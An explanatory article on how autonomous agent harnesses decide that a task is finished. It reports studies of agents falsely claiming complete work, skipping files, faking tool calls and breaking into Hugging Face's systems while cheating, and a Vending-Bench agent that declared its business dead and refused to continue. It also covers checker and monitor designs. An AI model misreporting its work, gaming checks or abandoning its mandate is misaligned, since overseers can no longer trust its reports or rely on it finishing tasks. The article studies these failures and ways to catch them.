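# Who decides that an autonomous agent's task is finished

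## What does it mean for an agent's task to be finished?

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again, without a person directing each step. People give agents jobs such as fixing a bug, searching the literature or rewriting a large program, and a run can last from a few seconds to several days. The principal is the person or organization the agent acts for and whose instructions it must follow. After a short job, the principal reads the answer and decides whether it is good enough. But a long job may end when nobody is watching, and "finished" can then mean different things.

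Suppose the owner of a small company asks an agent one evening to move the company's code from an old software library to a new one, says the tests must pass, and goes to bed. At 3 a.m. the tests pass. But the agent hasn't compiled two of the modules, and no test covers them. Compiling turns source code into a program that can run, and it would expose many leftover references to the old library. Meanwhile, the owner has cancelled the project by e-mail.

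### The agent loop

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documents the loop in five steps. The program around the model, called a harness, sends it a prompt, descriptions of the available tools, and the conversation so far. The model replies with text, tool calls (requests to read a file or run a command, for example), or both. The harness carries out the calls and sends the results back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call. The harness then returns the text of that reply as the result, along with the cost of the run.

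The same documentation gives the example of fixing the failing tests in one file. On the first turn, the model runs the tests and gets three failures. On the second, it reads the code and the test file. On the third, it edits the code and reruns the tests, which all pass. Its fourth reply is one sentence announcing the fix, and the run ends because that reply contains no tool call. The run would also have ended if the model had written that sentence alone on turn two, while the tests were still failing.

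Other coding agents share this design. GitHub's *The agent loop*, on the Copilot command-line tool, describes the harness as "purely mechanical" and the model as "the decision-maker for when to stop". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that the closing message in OpenAI's coding agent "signals a termination state". Bolin adds that this message may be a follow-up question to the user, so the loop ends the same way whether the agent has completed the job or is asking for help.

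Shorter descriptions tend to blur the difference between a finished task and a model that has stopped asking for tools. According to OpenAI's *Prompting* guide for Codex, the process "ends when the task is complete or you cancel it", and Anthropic also introduces its loop as one that repeats "until the task is complete". But the harness actually detects that the model has stopped asking for tools, which coincides with completion only when the model is right about its own work.

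*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) examines how the loops of 17 widely used agent frameworks decide whether to continue. Thirteen act on a signal that the model generates: a reply without tool calls, a set phrase in the text, or a call to a special tool for submitting the final answer. Three compute the decision in their own code, from a counter or from the recorded state of the work. The remaining framework's documentation was too thin to classify it. Relying on the model's own signal is therefore the usual design among well-known tools. The frameworks were selected for coverage, so 13 of 17 is not an estimate of the share of deployed agents that work this way.

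### Four senses of "finished"

In the most natural sense, a task is finished when the agent has reached the goal. To make that testable, a principal can set a completion condition beforehand, which states what must be true for the task to count as done. An agent can meet the condition without reaching the goal. In the overnight case, the condition was that the tests pass, and they do. The goal was a code base that works with the new library, and nobody knows yet whether the two uncompiled modules do. OpenAI's guide includes a sample goal for a similar job, moving a code base from JavaScript to TypeScript, that requires the app to compile under strict settings. Applying a condition of that kind to the whole code base would have required checking whether the two modules compile.

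A task can also be finished because the goal cannot be reached. *AgentAbstain* (2026) classifies the situations in which an agent should refrain from acting, including those where the available tools cannot achieve the goal with any settings or in any order. For example, if the new library had no equivalent for a function that the company's billing depends on, and the agent had no permission to write one, working longer would not help. Impossibility is harder to establish than success, because an agent can also fail repeatedly partway through a task that is difficult but feasible.

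An agent's mandate can also end before its goal is met. A mandate is the permission to act on a task, with its limits of purpose, time, cost and means. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) treats it as a record that the principal creates by authorization and can revoke, and gives the thermostat as a minimal example. Whoever sets the temperature gives the device its task, and can change or clear the setting at will. Keeping a room at 20 degrees has no point of completion, so the task ends only when someone withdraws it. Much agent work is like this, such as checking for new bug reports every hour.

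Agency law, which covers people and companies, has long treated the end of an agent's authority as separate from the completion of the work. Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* reproduces the rule from a standard summary of American common law. Authority can end by agreement, through the principal's death or loss of capacity, or because of circumstances from which the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal "no longer would assent". None of these requires the work to be finished. Whether the rules bind anyone who runs an AI agent is a separate legal question, but the distinction applies easily to AI agents.

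Lastly, the process may have simply stopped. The owner's laptop could have run out of battery, or the model could have written a paragraph about its plans without calling a tool. GitHub's harness distinguishes stopping from completion by emitting one event whenever the loop ends and a separate, optional one when the model declares the task fulfilled. Even that declaration is only a completion claim, the agent's own report that the task is done. Other software doesn't make this distinction. Wang and colleagues found that in OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, a text reply without a tool call sets the run's status to "finished", which the code defines as having completed the current task. An agent that stops halfway through with such a reply is therefore marked as finished, even though OpenHands has a separate status for stuck runs.

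Software that passes tasks between systems needs at least some of these distinctions. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* page on agent tasks lists completed, failed, canceled and input-required as different states, and only input-required is an interruption from which the task can continue. These states match the four senses only loosely. "Failed" means that the task ended with an error, but another attempt might still reach the goal.

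Whether the agent has reached the goal, and whether it could, are questions of fact. Anyone with access to the code can investigate them, and the answers don't depend on the owner's opinion. Whether the mandate is still in force is a question of authority, which inspecting the code can't settle. A mandate usually covers a purpose and lapses once the agent has achieved it, but an owner can also end a half-done project for no reason, and at 3 a.m. this one has. The agent no longer has authority to continue the migration, but nobody has verified whether the work is complete, and the process may still be running.

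### Premature stop and overrun

An agent makes a premature stop if it ends work before the task is done, and an overrun if it continues after the task is done or after the mandate has ended. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists similar errors in its taxonomy of agent failures, as "premature termination" and "termination miss". A termination miss covers only steps taken after the task is complete, while an overrun also includes continuing to work on an unfinished project that has been cancelled.

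When an agent stops too early, work is left undone, and often the greater harm is that the principal may believe it was done. In a simulated telephone-support job described by Wang and colleagues, the customer's connection had to reach at least 200 megabits per second. The agent measured 27.5 and declared the job done, and the harness stopped. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, writes that stopping too early turns "an unsupported intermediate state into a final answer". In the overnight case, if the owner had not cancelled, the agent would have reported success in the morning and the next release would have included two broken modules.

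When a benchmark scores every intermediate version of the work, researchers can estimate how much an agent would have gained by continuing. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 665 runs on AutoLab, a set of 36 research-engineering tasks with budgets of 2 to 12 hours. Two thirds of the runs ended because the agent stopped. For each early ending, the study looked for other runs of the same model on the same task that were still working at that moment and were within five points of its score. By the deadline, those runs had gained a further 4.8 points out of 100 on average, and 7.2 points on a second benchmark, made up of software projects. The goal in these tasks is the best score the agent can get, so there is often no point at which the job is plainly done, and some of the early stops may still have been a fair use of time.

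The first cost of overrun is money. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched 6,549 agent code repositories for loops that can keep calling a model or tool with no effective bound, and confirmed 68 such faults in 47 projects. In one, the program calls the model again as long as the model keeps requesting web searches. Each call costs more than the last because it must process the history added by earlier rounds. The paper also lists repeated side effects on outside systems, such as duplicate database entries or support tickets. The method finds only faults visible in the code's structure, so it would not count an agent that polishes a completed report until its budget runs out. Some endless loops also never reach the goal, so not all of them are overruns.

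Working past the end of the mandate is a problem even when the work is not wasted. The overnight agent may be doing excellent work at 3:30, but it is still changing a code base that its owner has asked it to leave alone.

Whether it is worse for an agent to stop too early or run too long depends on the job. Stopping too early is often easy to fix if somebody notices, because a harness such as Anthropic's can resume a session with its full context, whereas an agent that runs too long may already have sent the e-mails or deleted the old files. But an agent that stops halfway through converting a live database can leave it worse than either the old version or the new one.

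### Who could say that the task is over?

Termination authority is the right to declare a task over, after which the agent must stop working on it. The stopping rules in Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026), a guide to its coding agent, suggest four possible holders of this authority.

The agent itself can hold the authority: it judges that it has completed the task, and stops.

A checker is a program, model or person, separate from the working agent, that judges whether the completion condition has been met. If it hasn't, the checker can send the agent back to work. In Anthropic's coding tool, a second model does this under the "goal" command.

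The principal can accept the work, or cancel it at any stage.

A preset limit on turns, money or time can end a run without anyone judging the work. When a run hits one of these limits, Anthropic's harness returns an error instead of a final answer.

An agent can claim that its task is complete without having the authority to end it. In the design that Liu tests, the agent only proposes that it is done, and a fixed program compares the proposal with the recorded evidence before authorizing the stop.

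At 3 a.m. all four could end the migration, for different reasons. The agent could cite the test results, which are good evidence about the modules that the tests exercise. A checker that runs the same tests would get the same result, but one that compiles the whole code base might not. If the process reached a spending cap at that minute, it would halt because the money was gone. Wang and colleagues class such a cap as a "backstop, not evidence of task completion". If the e-mail really came from the owner, the project is over whatever the state of the code, because the person who authorized it has withdrawn the authorization.

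An agent may not know that its owner no longer wants the job done. It has only the prompt, the conversation and whatever its tools return, so it won't learn of an e-mail in an inbox it never opens. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) reproduces this situation in an experiment where an agent reads an approval and the experimenters then revoke it, visibly in some runs and silently in others. The agency-law test also depends largely on what the agent has seen. An agent that opened the mailbox at 2 a.m. to fetch a password and saw the subject line has reason to conclude that the owner no longer assents, but an agent without access to the mailbox has no such reason and will continue the unwanted job.

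Armies have long faced the same combination of standing orders, poor communications and messages that the enemy may have forged. Their records show what soldiers in that position did when they were told the war was over. One of them, the Japanese lieutenant Hiroo Onoda, held out in the Philippines until 1974.

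## How good are AI agents at telling when their work is done?

Most agent software ends a run when the model stops calling tools, so it relies on the model to judge its own work. In 2026 several research groups tested that judgment by comparing agents' final reports with records of what they had done. They found that agents often report work as finished when it isn't, though the rate varies a lot between models and jobs. Agents also make the opposite mistake of continuing when nothing useful is left to do.

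### Reviews that skipped files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tests 12 models on OverclaimBench, a set of five jobs that each require an agent to read a whole folder of files. The jobs are to plan a software team's next round of work, vet a collection of mathematical proofs, audit a billing service for security problems, review an infrastructure configuration, and say whether a payments service is ready for release. Each model was run 20 times on each job, but Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three jobs that involved code, which left 1,140 runs.

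The jobs were feasible, since each folder fitted in the models' context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once). The prompts neither pressured the agents nor told them to cheat. The researchers searched each run's log for text that had reached the model, and counted a file as read if that text included even one line unique to the file. Even on this lenient count, the agents left at least one file completely unread in 67.9% of runs.

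A separate model then compared each final report with the list of unread files. In 409 of the 774 incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 213 its report didn't mention the unread files. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading. Together, these reports make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs. In the other 152, the agent admitted that it had skipped some files.

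The share of incomplete runs that were misleading ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. The models also misled in different ways. Opus 5 always addressed coverage, making false claims in 36 runs and admitting to unread files in 25, while Grok-4.6 made false claims in 8 runs but did not mention the unread files in 54. Within the Claude and GPT families, the more capable models were no more likely to disclose unread files than the weaker ones.

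The researchers had planted defects in the folders, so they could also measure how many the agents missed. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but anyone reading their reports knew to look further. False claims were about equally common whether the agent had read under a tenth of the material or almost all of it, so a reader can infer very little from the claim about how much work the agent did.

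These rates come from long, tedious reviews, and an agent that has to fix one failing test has much less opportunity to skip anything. The researchers made the folders large and spread the evidence for each defect over several files, partly because simpler folders didn't reliably produce the behavior. They also designed the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have put Anthropic's models at a disadvantage.

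### Reports from real projects

A study of ordinary use found a lower rate, though for a broader kind of error. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 work reports from SWE-chat, a collection of logged conversations between developers and coding agents working on public code. They checked each report against the log that preceded it and found that 162, or 37%, contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the log supported. Some of these claims were small, such as a wrong count of files, so 37% isn't the rate at which agents wrongly announce that a job is done. The developers had also opted in to logging, and sessions they abandoned may be missing.

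The researchers classified the errors in a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then conceded were wrong. Agents had overstated their success in 69% of them. Often the agent had left out part of the job (110 claims) or promised behavior that failed under some condition the user cared about (71 claims). In another 56, it had treated an intermediate result as proof that everything worked. One agent tested a plugin against a simulated client, saw it start in 19 milliseconds and assured the user that it would start normally, but it still hung on the user's next attempt. The remaining claims misreported what a check had found, credited work to the wrong file or version, or gave a faulty technical explanation. Users had noticed all of these errors, so subtler ones are probably more common than the sample suggests.

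In one case, an agent was asked to update an existing pull request, a proposed set of changes to a shared code base. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests successfully, uploaded the result and reported "Done." The user objected that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent tried uploading under a different name, which changed nothing, then found that it had been sending the work to the project's main repository, while the pull request drew on a contributor's separate copy. It uploaded the merged code to that copy and confirmed that the conflicts were gone.

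The agent had done real work before saying "Done", and the tests had passed, but it hadn't looked at the pull request, which was the one thing the user had asked it to change. Resolving a challenged claim took a median of three further user messages and under six minutes of recorded agent time, so a false claim is often quick to correct if someone catches it. Yang and colleagues couldn't measure the consequences of false claims that nobody caught.

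### Robots that have to say whether they succeeded

A coding agent can usually write its final report however it likes and leave out any problems. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) requires the agent to state whether it succeeded when it ends a task by calling a function named "done". The agents write code to control a simulated two-armed robot, using camera images and contact readings, in 25 tasks such as stacking objects or passing one from hand to hand. A hidden program checks the physical result, but the agent never sees the outcome.

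The study covers 675 attempts by nine combinations of model and harness, whose success rates ran from 2.7% to 73.3%. These are the verdicts from the three strongest combinations, with 75 attempts each:

| Agent's verdict and actual result | GPT-6 Astra (Codex) | Claude Opus 5 (reference harness) | Claude Opus 5 (Claude Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed success, had succeeded | 54 | 36 | 30 |
| Claimed success, had failed | 3 | 13 | 11 |
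| Claimed failure, had failed | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Claimed failure, had succeeded | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hit a limit before giving a verdict | 3 | 12 | 21 |

When GPT-6 Astra claimed success, it was right 54 times out of 57. More than a quarter of Opus 5's claims of success were wrong in each of its two harnesses. Both models rarely doubted a real success, so the difference was in how well they recognized failure. When Opus 5 had failed and gave a verdict on its work, the verdict was right only about half the time.

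Astra's record here is much better than anything in OverclaimBench, which tested older OpenAI models. Part of the reason may be that the robot agents had to answer yes or no, while the file reviewers could leave the gap out of their reports. But Astra's record rests on only 20 failures, on tasks with one fixed starting scene each, and Astra ran in a different harness from Opus 5. Claude Sonnet 5, in the last row of the table, gave no verdict in 70 of its 75 attempts, which isn't the same as giving a wrong one. In 69 of those 70, it had run out of time or tool calls.

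### Stopping too early and running too long

An agent that falsely reports success has usually also stopped too early. Besides premature termination and termination miss, Bi and colleagues list a third error, the "step loop", where an agent repeats earlier steps for no reason. Unlike a termination miss, a step loop can happen before the task is finished. They class all three as failures of control flow, meaning the order in which steps run and when they end, and treat them as separate from failures of reasoning. In practice the two overlap, since an agent that stops early has often reasoned badly about what was left to do.

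The same model can stop too early or too late. In *UltraHorizon*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave five models puzzles in which an agent runs experiments until it can state a set of hidden rules. In one puzzle, the agent enters pairs of five-letter sequences and sees how the rules transform them. In another, it moves around a grid and works out how each symbol affects its score and energy. Some models submitted their answers too early and others too late, so the researchers ran each puzzle both with a fixed number of experiments and with the agent free to choose how many to run.

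Given the choice, all five models cut their tool calls on the sequence puzzle by about two thirds or more. Qwen3-235b went from 99 calls to 25, and its score fell by 6.4 points. On the grid, it used more calls when free to choose, 138 against 89. Stopping early didn't always lower scores. In a third puzzle, about the genetics of an invented organism, DeepSeek-V3 went from 71 calls to 12 and scored slightly higher. These models date from 2025, so their scores are out of date, but the test makes it hard to describe a model as simply hasty or slow. Zheng and colleagues more recently found that early stops lowered agents' scores on research-engineering tasks by about five points, but that figure is an average over runs that differ a good deal.

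Endless loops often have a more ordinary cause, which is the lack of a firm limit on repetition. To find the 68 faults mentioned earlier, Hou and colleagues translated each project's code into a common description of its model calls, tool calls and stored data. They then traced every path by which a step's output could lead back to that step, and flagged those that could repeat a costly action without a firm limit. This produced 340 candidates. A language model discarded most of them, and human reviewers confirmed 68 of the remaining 74.

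All 68 lacked a firm limit on repetition. In 28 of them, whether to try again depended on a tool's result, and in 26, whether to stop depended on the model's own output. For example, a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA requires the model to return either a tool call or usable text. If the reply is empty, the program adds a message asking for "a real output" and calls the model again, with no cap on the number of retries. The common agent frameworks offer such caps, but developers leave them out or attach them to the wrong part of the program.

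So these loops are mostly the programmer's mistake, and a counter would stop them even if the model's judgment didn't improve. The confirmed faults affect fewer than 1% of the projects searched. The study doesn't cover agents that ignore an order to stop, which is a different problem from failing to notice that a job is over.

### The vending machine that wouldn't close

An agent can also decide that its task is over when the principal hasn't ended it. The best-known example comes from *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), in which a model gets $500 and a simulated vending machine to run, with a fee of $2 a day. The model orders stock by e-mail, and a sub-agent puts the goods in the machine. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the business can't pay its fee for ten days in a row.

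In the shortest run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent told the sub-agent to fill the machine before the goods had arrived, and got error messages. It also misremembered the rules and treated ten days without a sale as the point of failure. It wrote to an executive team that didn't exist, then announced that the business was closing. The announcement had no effect on the simulation, which kept charging $2 a day, and the agent reported the charges to the FBI as cybercrime. It refused repeated automatic prompts to continue its mission, replying that "the business is dead". By the end it was sending empty messages.

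The agent still had $476 by its own count, and the goods were on their way, so it only needed to wait for the delivery notice. Its mandate was still in force, and it had no authority to end the mandate by declaring it over. Other models in the study gave up after the same mistake about delivery times. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared failure at message 245. More than 800 messages later, it noticed that a delivery e-mail had arrived after its attempt to restock, and it went back to selling.

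Newer models run such businesses for much longer. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version that lasts a full simulated year and adds adversarial suppliers. A slide from an Andon Labs talk, published by AI Engineer (2026), shows results rising by about $800 a month for Western models and $1,050 for Chinese ones. The slide includes only models that made a profit, so it doesn't show how many still break down.

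*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) went further and put each agent in charge of 20 machines for 180 simulated days. It tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and four of them did worse than a simple program that follows fixed stocking rules. The agents had trouble working out which actions were feasible, bought stock badly and made poor use of feedback. These are mistakes in running a business, a different kind of error from declaring that the business has failed while it still has $476 in the bank.

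### Why agents misjudge their own work

The most common suspicion is that training rewards work that looks finished. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If the grader sees only the final report, a convincing report can score as high as a completed job. This hardly matters on short tasks, because doing the work is easy. Longer tasks take more effort to complete, but claiming to have completed them is no harder.

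Smyth and colleagues proposed this as a possible explanation but didn't test it. They also suggest that the same thing could happen if the graders made no mistakes, because the training tasks may have been easy enough that agents always did what they reported. Training would then never have separated doing the work from reporting it, and the difference would appear only on harder jobs.

Some direct evidence supports the first version. Smyth and colleagues recount that OpenAI traced false claims by its o3 model to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI reported reducing these claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. But it released the GPT-5.6 models after that change, and 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews were misleading. Training a model to admit that a task is impossible may not teach it to admit that it skipped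 the tedious part of a task it could have finished. The evidence on premature stops is somewhat firmer. Smyth and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which training on short episodes led agents to stop early even when they had room to continue.

Two of the studies provide evidence against lost context as the main cause of these failures, although an agent that can no longer see its early instructions can't check its work against them. In OverclaimBench, agents skipped files even though all the files fitted in the context window. Backlund and Petersson compared the day on which each model's memory filled up with the day on which it stopped making sales, and found almost no relationship (a correlation of 0.17 across nine models). Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full. When they varied the memory of GPT-4o mini, agents with more memory did worse.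 The correlation is weak evidence because it rests on only nine averages, however, and losing an instruction could still matter in runs that last for days.

A third explanation is that models are bad at estimating what information they're missing. To stop at the right time, an agent has to compare the answer it could give now with the one it could give after more work, which requires guessing what it would find. Researchers have tested this explanation by training models to make the comparison.

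### Training a model to compare stopping with continuing

*CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) mainly uses simulated medical interviews. One model asks a patient questions, and after each answer a second model decides whether to stop and hand the conversation to a third, which makes the diagnosis. An interview that stops after t questions scores γᵗ × r, where r measures how good the diagnosis is and γ is a number no greater than 1 that slightly lowers the score for each further question.

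Suppose γ is 0.95 and the chance of a correct diagnosis is 60% now. If there is time for only one more question, asking it is worthwhile if it would raise that chance above 0.60 / 0.95, or about 63%. The chance after the question isn't available to the model in advance, because it depends on an answer the patient hasn't given yet.

To teach a model the comparison, the researchers looked for interviews in which a single question raised the chance of a correct diagnosis by at least 50 percentage points. They copied each interview but replaced that question with a less useful one that left the chance below 30%. They labeled the original "terminate" and the copy "continue". Because the two are equally long and differ only in their last exchange, a model can't learn to tell them apart by length. GPT-4o then wrote an explanation for each label, and the researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B,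 on the results.

Before training, the small model rarely chose to stop, however much the patient had revealed. Ordinary training on labeled interviews taught it to stop when the conversation got long. After training on the pairs, it tended to stop at the exchanges that made the diagnosis possible. It outperformed a rule that always stops after the model's average number of questions, though by a smaller margin on skin conditions, which it hadn't trained on. In competition mathematics, where the decision is when to stop thinking, another small model trained this way solved more problems with less text.

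Most of the improvement came from the paired examples. When Liu and colleagues asked models to tell a sufficient interview from its insufficient copy, the untrained model was right 57% of the time and a model trained on pairs alone 85%. Adding the written explanations lowered this to 66%. The researchers argue that explanations still help the model generalize, but their evidence comes from a test set of about 30 conversations.

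This is good evidence that a model can learn when to stop, at least in a small and well-defined setting. The method needs an estimate of the chance of success at every step, which the researchers got by having a model attempt each diagnosis 50 times. Doing that for a software migration that takes all night would be expensive.

### Mistakes and deception

An agent can falsely claim to have finished a task without lying. Smyth and colleagues count a report as an overclaim if the agent's own log contradicts it, and infer nothing about intent. The agent that updated the wrong repository had seen its upload succeed, and seems to have made an honest mistake. An agent that says it read a file it never opened is harder to excuse, but it may be producing the sentence that normally ends a review without consulting its log.

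Some agents do falsify the record. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, and the agents had expected a scorer to read the transcripts. Faking tool calls is much closer to deception than leaving a gap in a file review unmentioned, and the overclaiming rates shouldn't be read as a measure of deception.

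An agent's log often contains enough evidence to show that a claim in its work report is unfaithful. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a set of reports with their logs and asked it to find unfaithful claims. It flagged 60% of those that human annotators had identified. A detector they built on the same model, with specific checks for the kinds of error they had found, flagged 87%, and nine out of ten of its flags were correct.

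## Can a separate checker decide that the work is done?

A program that can spot false claims in an agent's log could also check the work before the run ends. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each added a command called /goal to their coding tools. OpenAI's version lets the working model judge whether it has met its goal, while Anthropic's gives that judgment to a second model. Sean Brownell, a director at the software company Sprinklr, told VentureBeat that "the model doing the work is the worst judge of whether it's done". VentureBeat's comparison of the two commands opens with a case much like the overnight migration, in which the run seemed to have succeeded but several pieces had never compiled, and it took days for anyone to notice.

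Both commands start with the user writing a completion condition. The tool then keeps starting new turns until the condition holds. A turn here is a full pass through the agent loop, up to the reply that would normally end the run.

### Codex: the worker audits itself

The command first appeared in Codex on 30 April, according to *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (Willison, 2026), and the Japanese technology site gihyo.jp (2026) reported its general release on 21 May. Anthropic released its version in the week of 11 May, according to its release notes (Anthropic, 2026).

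In Codex, the text of the goal is both the first instruction and the completion criteria. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex itself decides from that text whether the task is complete. OpenAI's guide *Follow a goal* says the run stops when Codex is "confident it has reached the stopping condition", and tells users to treat the run as a background task they don't need to monitor.

Codex pushes the model to check its own work. *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, a Chinese-language reading of the source code, reproduces the message that Codex adds when a turn ends with the goal still active. Under these instructions, the model must treat completion as unproven, derive concrete requirements from the goal, and check them against the current state of the work. It must not substitute a smaller goal that it has already reached, and its audit "must prove completion, not merely fail to find obvious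 remaining work". To end the goal, the model calls a tool that accepts only two values, "complete" and "blocked". The instructions allow "blocked" only when an obstacle has persisted for at least three turns in a row.

The model has little control over the rest of the process. *Codex Source Dive (II)*, another reading of the code, explains that the user can set, pause or clear the goal, while the program counts tokens and time. If the budget runs out, the program marks the goal as "budget-limited" rather than complete. It also won't start another turn by itself if the last turn it started produced no real activity, or if a message from the user is waiting.

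But the model that writes the report still makes the decision that matters most for false reports. The audit is only an instruction, and models don't always follow instructions when the work is tedious. The security firm Trail of Bits used goal mode to look for bugs in open-source software. Its *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that Codex tends to skip parts of a code base even when explicitly asked to read everything. The firm's engineers built a separate tool to record which lines Codex had read.

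### Claude Code: a second model reads the conversation

Suppose the owner in the overnight case had typed this condition into Claude Code before going to bed: every module compiles against the new library, all tests pass and no test file has changed, or stop after 40 turns. Claude Code treats the condition as the first instruction and starts work at once. Each time Claude finishes a turn, the program normally sends the condition and the conversation so far to a second model, by default a small, fast one. Anthropic's documentation lists three verdicts that this model can return, each with a short reason:

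- **Not yet met:** Claude starts another turn and uses the reason as guidance.
- **Met:** the program clears the goal and records it as achieved.
- **Impossible:** the second model has judged that nothing can ever satisfy the condition, so the program clears the goal and records it as failed.

In May, VentureBeat described only two outcomes, done or not done, so the third seems to have been added later. The third outcome lets a small model abandon a job as well as accept it.

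The judge sees only what the worker has put into the conversation, including the output of any commands the worker chose to run. It does not run commands or open files itself. If Claude compiles the whole project and two modules fail, the errors appear in the conversation and the judge can point to them. If Claude compiles only the modules it has edited, the judge sees no errors and has to notice that two modules were not compiled. Even GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model, missed many unfaithful claims when it checked agents' reports against their logs without special guidance, so a small model probably misses more.

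Anthropic therefore advises users to choose a result that Claude's own output can demonstrate, and to say how Claude should prove it, such as by running a specific test command that must exit without an error. Even the limit of 40 turns relies on Claude's output. Claude reports its progress against the limit and the judge reads that report, so the limit is weaker than a cap that the harness enforces by counting turns.

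If a command or sub-agent is still running when Claude's turn ends, the program skips the judge and waits for a turn that ends with nothing running. When the background work finishes, its result starts a new turn. If the work has kept the goal waiting for 30 minutes, Claude gets a check-in with a list of the running tasks and instructions to read their output and fix or stop any that are stuck. The next check-in comes an hour later, then every two hours.

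In an interactive session, the program can start a turn just to deliver a check-in, but it does this at most three times per goal until the user sends another prompt. If a test run hung at 11 p.m. and Claude kept deciding to wait, the check-ins would come at 11:30, 12:30 and 2:30, then stop until the user sent another prompt. Earlier versions had no limit, so an idle session could keep starting turns indefinitely.

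The loop can also stop without a verdict. If Claude answers the judge for several turns in a row without using a tool, the program returns control to the user and leaves the goal in place. An error that only the user can fix, such as an exhausted credit balance, clears the goal. After a temporary fault such as a dropped connection, the program retries up to three times and then pauses.

If the session ends while a goal is active, resuming the session restores the goal's condition but resets the turn count, timer and token count, so the status display shows only usage since the restart. The program doesn't restore goals that the judge has accepted or the user has cleared.

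None of the three verdicts covers a project that its owner has cancelled by e-mail. The judge checks only whether the condition holds, so it would keep sending Claude back to work on a cancelled migration. To stop the work, the owner has to clear the goal or interrupt the program.

### How much does a second judge help?

The best comparison of self-checking with outside review is Zhang, Zhu and colleagues' *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), which tested 17 verification designs on seven coding models. In eight of the designs, the harness reopens the work when the agent tries to finish and prompts the agent to check again. In four others, a separate model, the critic, starts with a fresh context, inspects the work, runs its own tests and sends its findings to the agent. The critic was the same low-cost model throughout and couldn't change the work itself.

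On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line jobs, self-checking at the end raised the average success rate by 0.7 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the design, and the critic raised it by 5.9 to 9.5. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, self-checking changed the rate by between -0.5 and +6.2 points, and the critic raised it by 3.9 to 6.6. The best self-check on SWE-bench was nearly as good as the best critic, but it cost much more. Designs that rejected the agent's first claim of completion added about 50 to 75% to the cost of a run. The critic and the agent's repairs together added 13 to 25% on Terminal-Bench and at most 4% on SWE-bench.

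In one Terminal-Bench job, an agent translated a COBOL program into Python, and the result passed the agent's own checks. The critic then tried a transaction that pushed a balance below zero. The Python program wrote a minus sign that the original format leaves out, which broke the record. The agent then fixed the error. Rechecking by the agent itself sometimes made things worse. When Kimi-K2.7-Code was told to check a web deployment again, it published test content to the live branches and left it there, so it failed a job that it had passed without the extra check.

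The study used only about 30 tasks from each benchmark, so small differences between designs are weak evidence. It also didn't test a judge like Claude Code's, which is separate from the worker but can only read the conversation. The critics' advantage may come largely from their ability to try cases that the worker overlooked, and a judge like Claude Code's can request such tests but not run them.

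More rounds of review helped, but by less each time. In one design, success on Terminal-Bench rose from 62.7% with one round to 65.6% with two and 66.1% with four, so about a third of attempts still failed after four rounds.

A checker that inspects the work directly can still approve most of the failures. In *StateAct*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) built a final gate for an agent that does office work on a desktop computer. The gate has access to the original instruction and the saved files but not to the agent's account of what it did, so a persuasive report can't affect its decision. In one case, the agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. The gate sent the agent back because only 8 events had reached the calendar, even though the downloads folder held a complete copy.

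Of 108 tasks, 76 reached the gate with an imperfect result, and the gate passed 68 of them. It was good at finding missing files, unsaved changes and results in the wrong place. Most of the results it wrongly passed contained wrong values or reasoning errors. The gate read the same sources as the agent and interpreted them the same way, so it reached the same wrong answer. Still, removing the gate lowered the share of tasks completed perfectly from 26.9% to 23.1%. This modest benefit is close to the smallest gain that Zhang and colleagues found with a critic on SWE-bench.

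Completeness is easier to check when the job consists of items that can be counted. *StructAgent* (2026) describes an agent that had to fill in the host city for three AI conferences over seven years. The agent claimed to be done when it had filled only 8 of the 21 cells, and the auditor kept the task open until all 21 were filled, though a full table can still contain the wrong city. *Push Your Agent* (2026) defines a stricter gate, which lets the run end only after an outside test has accepted the required number of items. The gate doesn't make the agent better at finding valid items. If the user asked for 20 and only 18 exist, the agent will work until its budget runs out.

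### Evidence-carrying termination

The checkers in Claude Code and in the studies by Zhang and by Yang are language models and can misread the evidence. In Liu's design, evidence-carrying termination, a fixed program makes the final decision. The agent has to submit a structured claim that cites its evidence, and the program either accepts the claim or has the agent continue.

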